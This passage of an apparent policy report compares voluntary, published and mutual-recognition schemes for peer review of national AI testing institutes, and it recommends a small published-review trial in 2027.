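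The second Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the Dialogue has no mandate to meet again after that. Its co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priorities, but *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) points out that wide membership makes substantive agreement harder. The Dialogue could still help a review scheme win support, because governments put help with building their own capacity first in the consultations before Geneva. A peer review that came with training would provide some of that help.

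Certification of countries and an international inspectorate are not feasible for now, because both would require the United States and China to accept outside judgement on matters they treat as strategic. A scheme that a few willing bodies can start by themselves is realistic.

### Comparing three forms of review

| | Purely voluntary | Voluntary, with compulsory publication | Condition of mutual recognition |
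|---|---|---|---|
| Why a body would take part | Advice and reputation | Advice, and credibility with the public | Other bodies accept its test results |
| What happens to a critical report | The host can keep it private | It appears, with sensitive details removed | It appears, and other bodies may stop accepting some results |
| Main weakness | Nobody outside may learn of a serious fault | Bodies with the most to hide stay away | Hosts press for a pass, and bodies repeat fewer tests |
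| Prospects in late 2026 | Possible at once | Possible among a few bodies | Possible as a trial for simple tests |

A purely voluntary review would attract the most host governments. It would also repeat the IRRS's biggest weakness, since a government could invite reviewers, receive a damaging report and tell the public only that the visit took place.

Under compulsory publication, a body that joins can't withhold its report, but each body is still free to stay out, and some would. Suppose three of ten bodies refused to sign an agreement to publish. The scheme would lose three reviews, but the other seven reports would be more useful to readers, and the secretariat could list which bodies had signed. Journalists and legislators in the other three countries could then ask why theirs had not. Aviation moved in this direction when states that had once chosen how much to reveal agreed to let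 ICAO publish their results.

Mutual recognition would give bodies a more practical reason to take part. If the British institute had passed a recent review of its chemistry tests, for example, the Japanese and Canadian institutes could accept its chemistry results for a new model and use their own staff for other work. Developers would have to arrange fewer tests. The benefit would be largest in the EU, where a test result can support a legal decision, and smaller in countries where a result only informs advice.

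Institutes that recognize each other's results can also spread a mistake. Suppose each of three institutes has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous capability. If they test separately and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If two of them accept the first institute's result instead, the chance is 20%. In reality the institutes share many methods, so the chance with separate tests would be higher than 0.8%, but still lower than 20%.

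Institutes could therefore recognise each other's routine automated tests and keep at least two independent tests for capabilities that could cause mass casualties. Each recognition should cover one kind of test and expire after about a year. ICAO's new deputy director for monitoring sees a need to consider time limits on old audit results, and AI tests go out of date much faster than aviation law.

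Evidence from other fields suggests that the best starting point is a voluntary review with compulsory publication, which three or four institutes could try in 2027. Once each had completed a review and a follow-up, they could agree to recognize one another's results on one simple test. If a body later failed, it would lose recognition for that test alone, and the others would go back to running the test themselves. The loss would matter to the body, but it would be small enough that its managers might still tell reviewers the truth.
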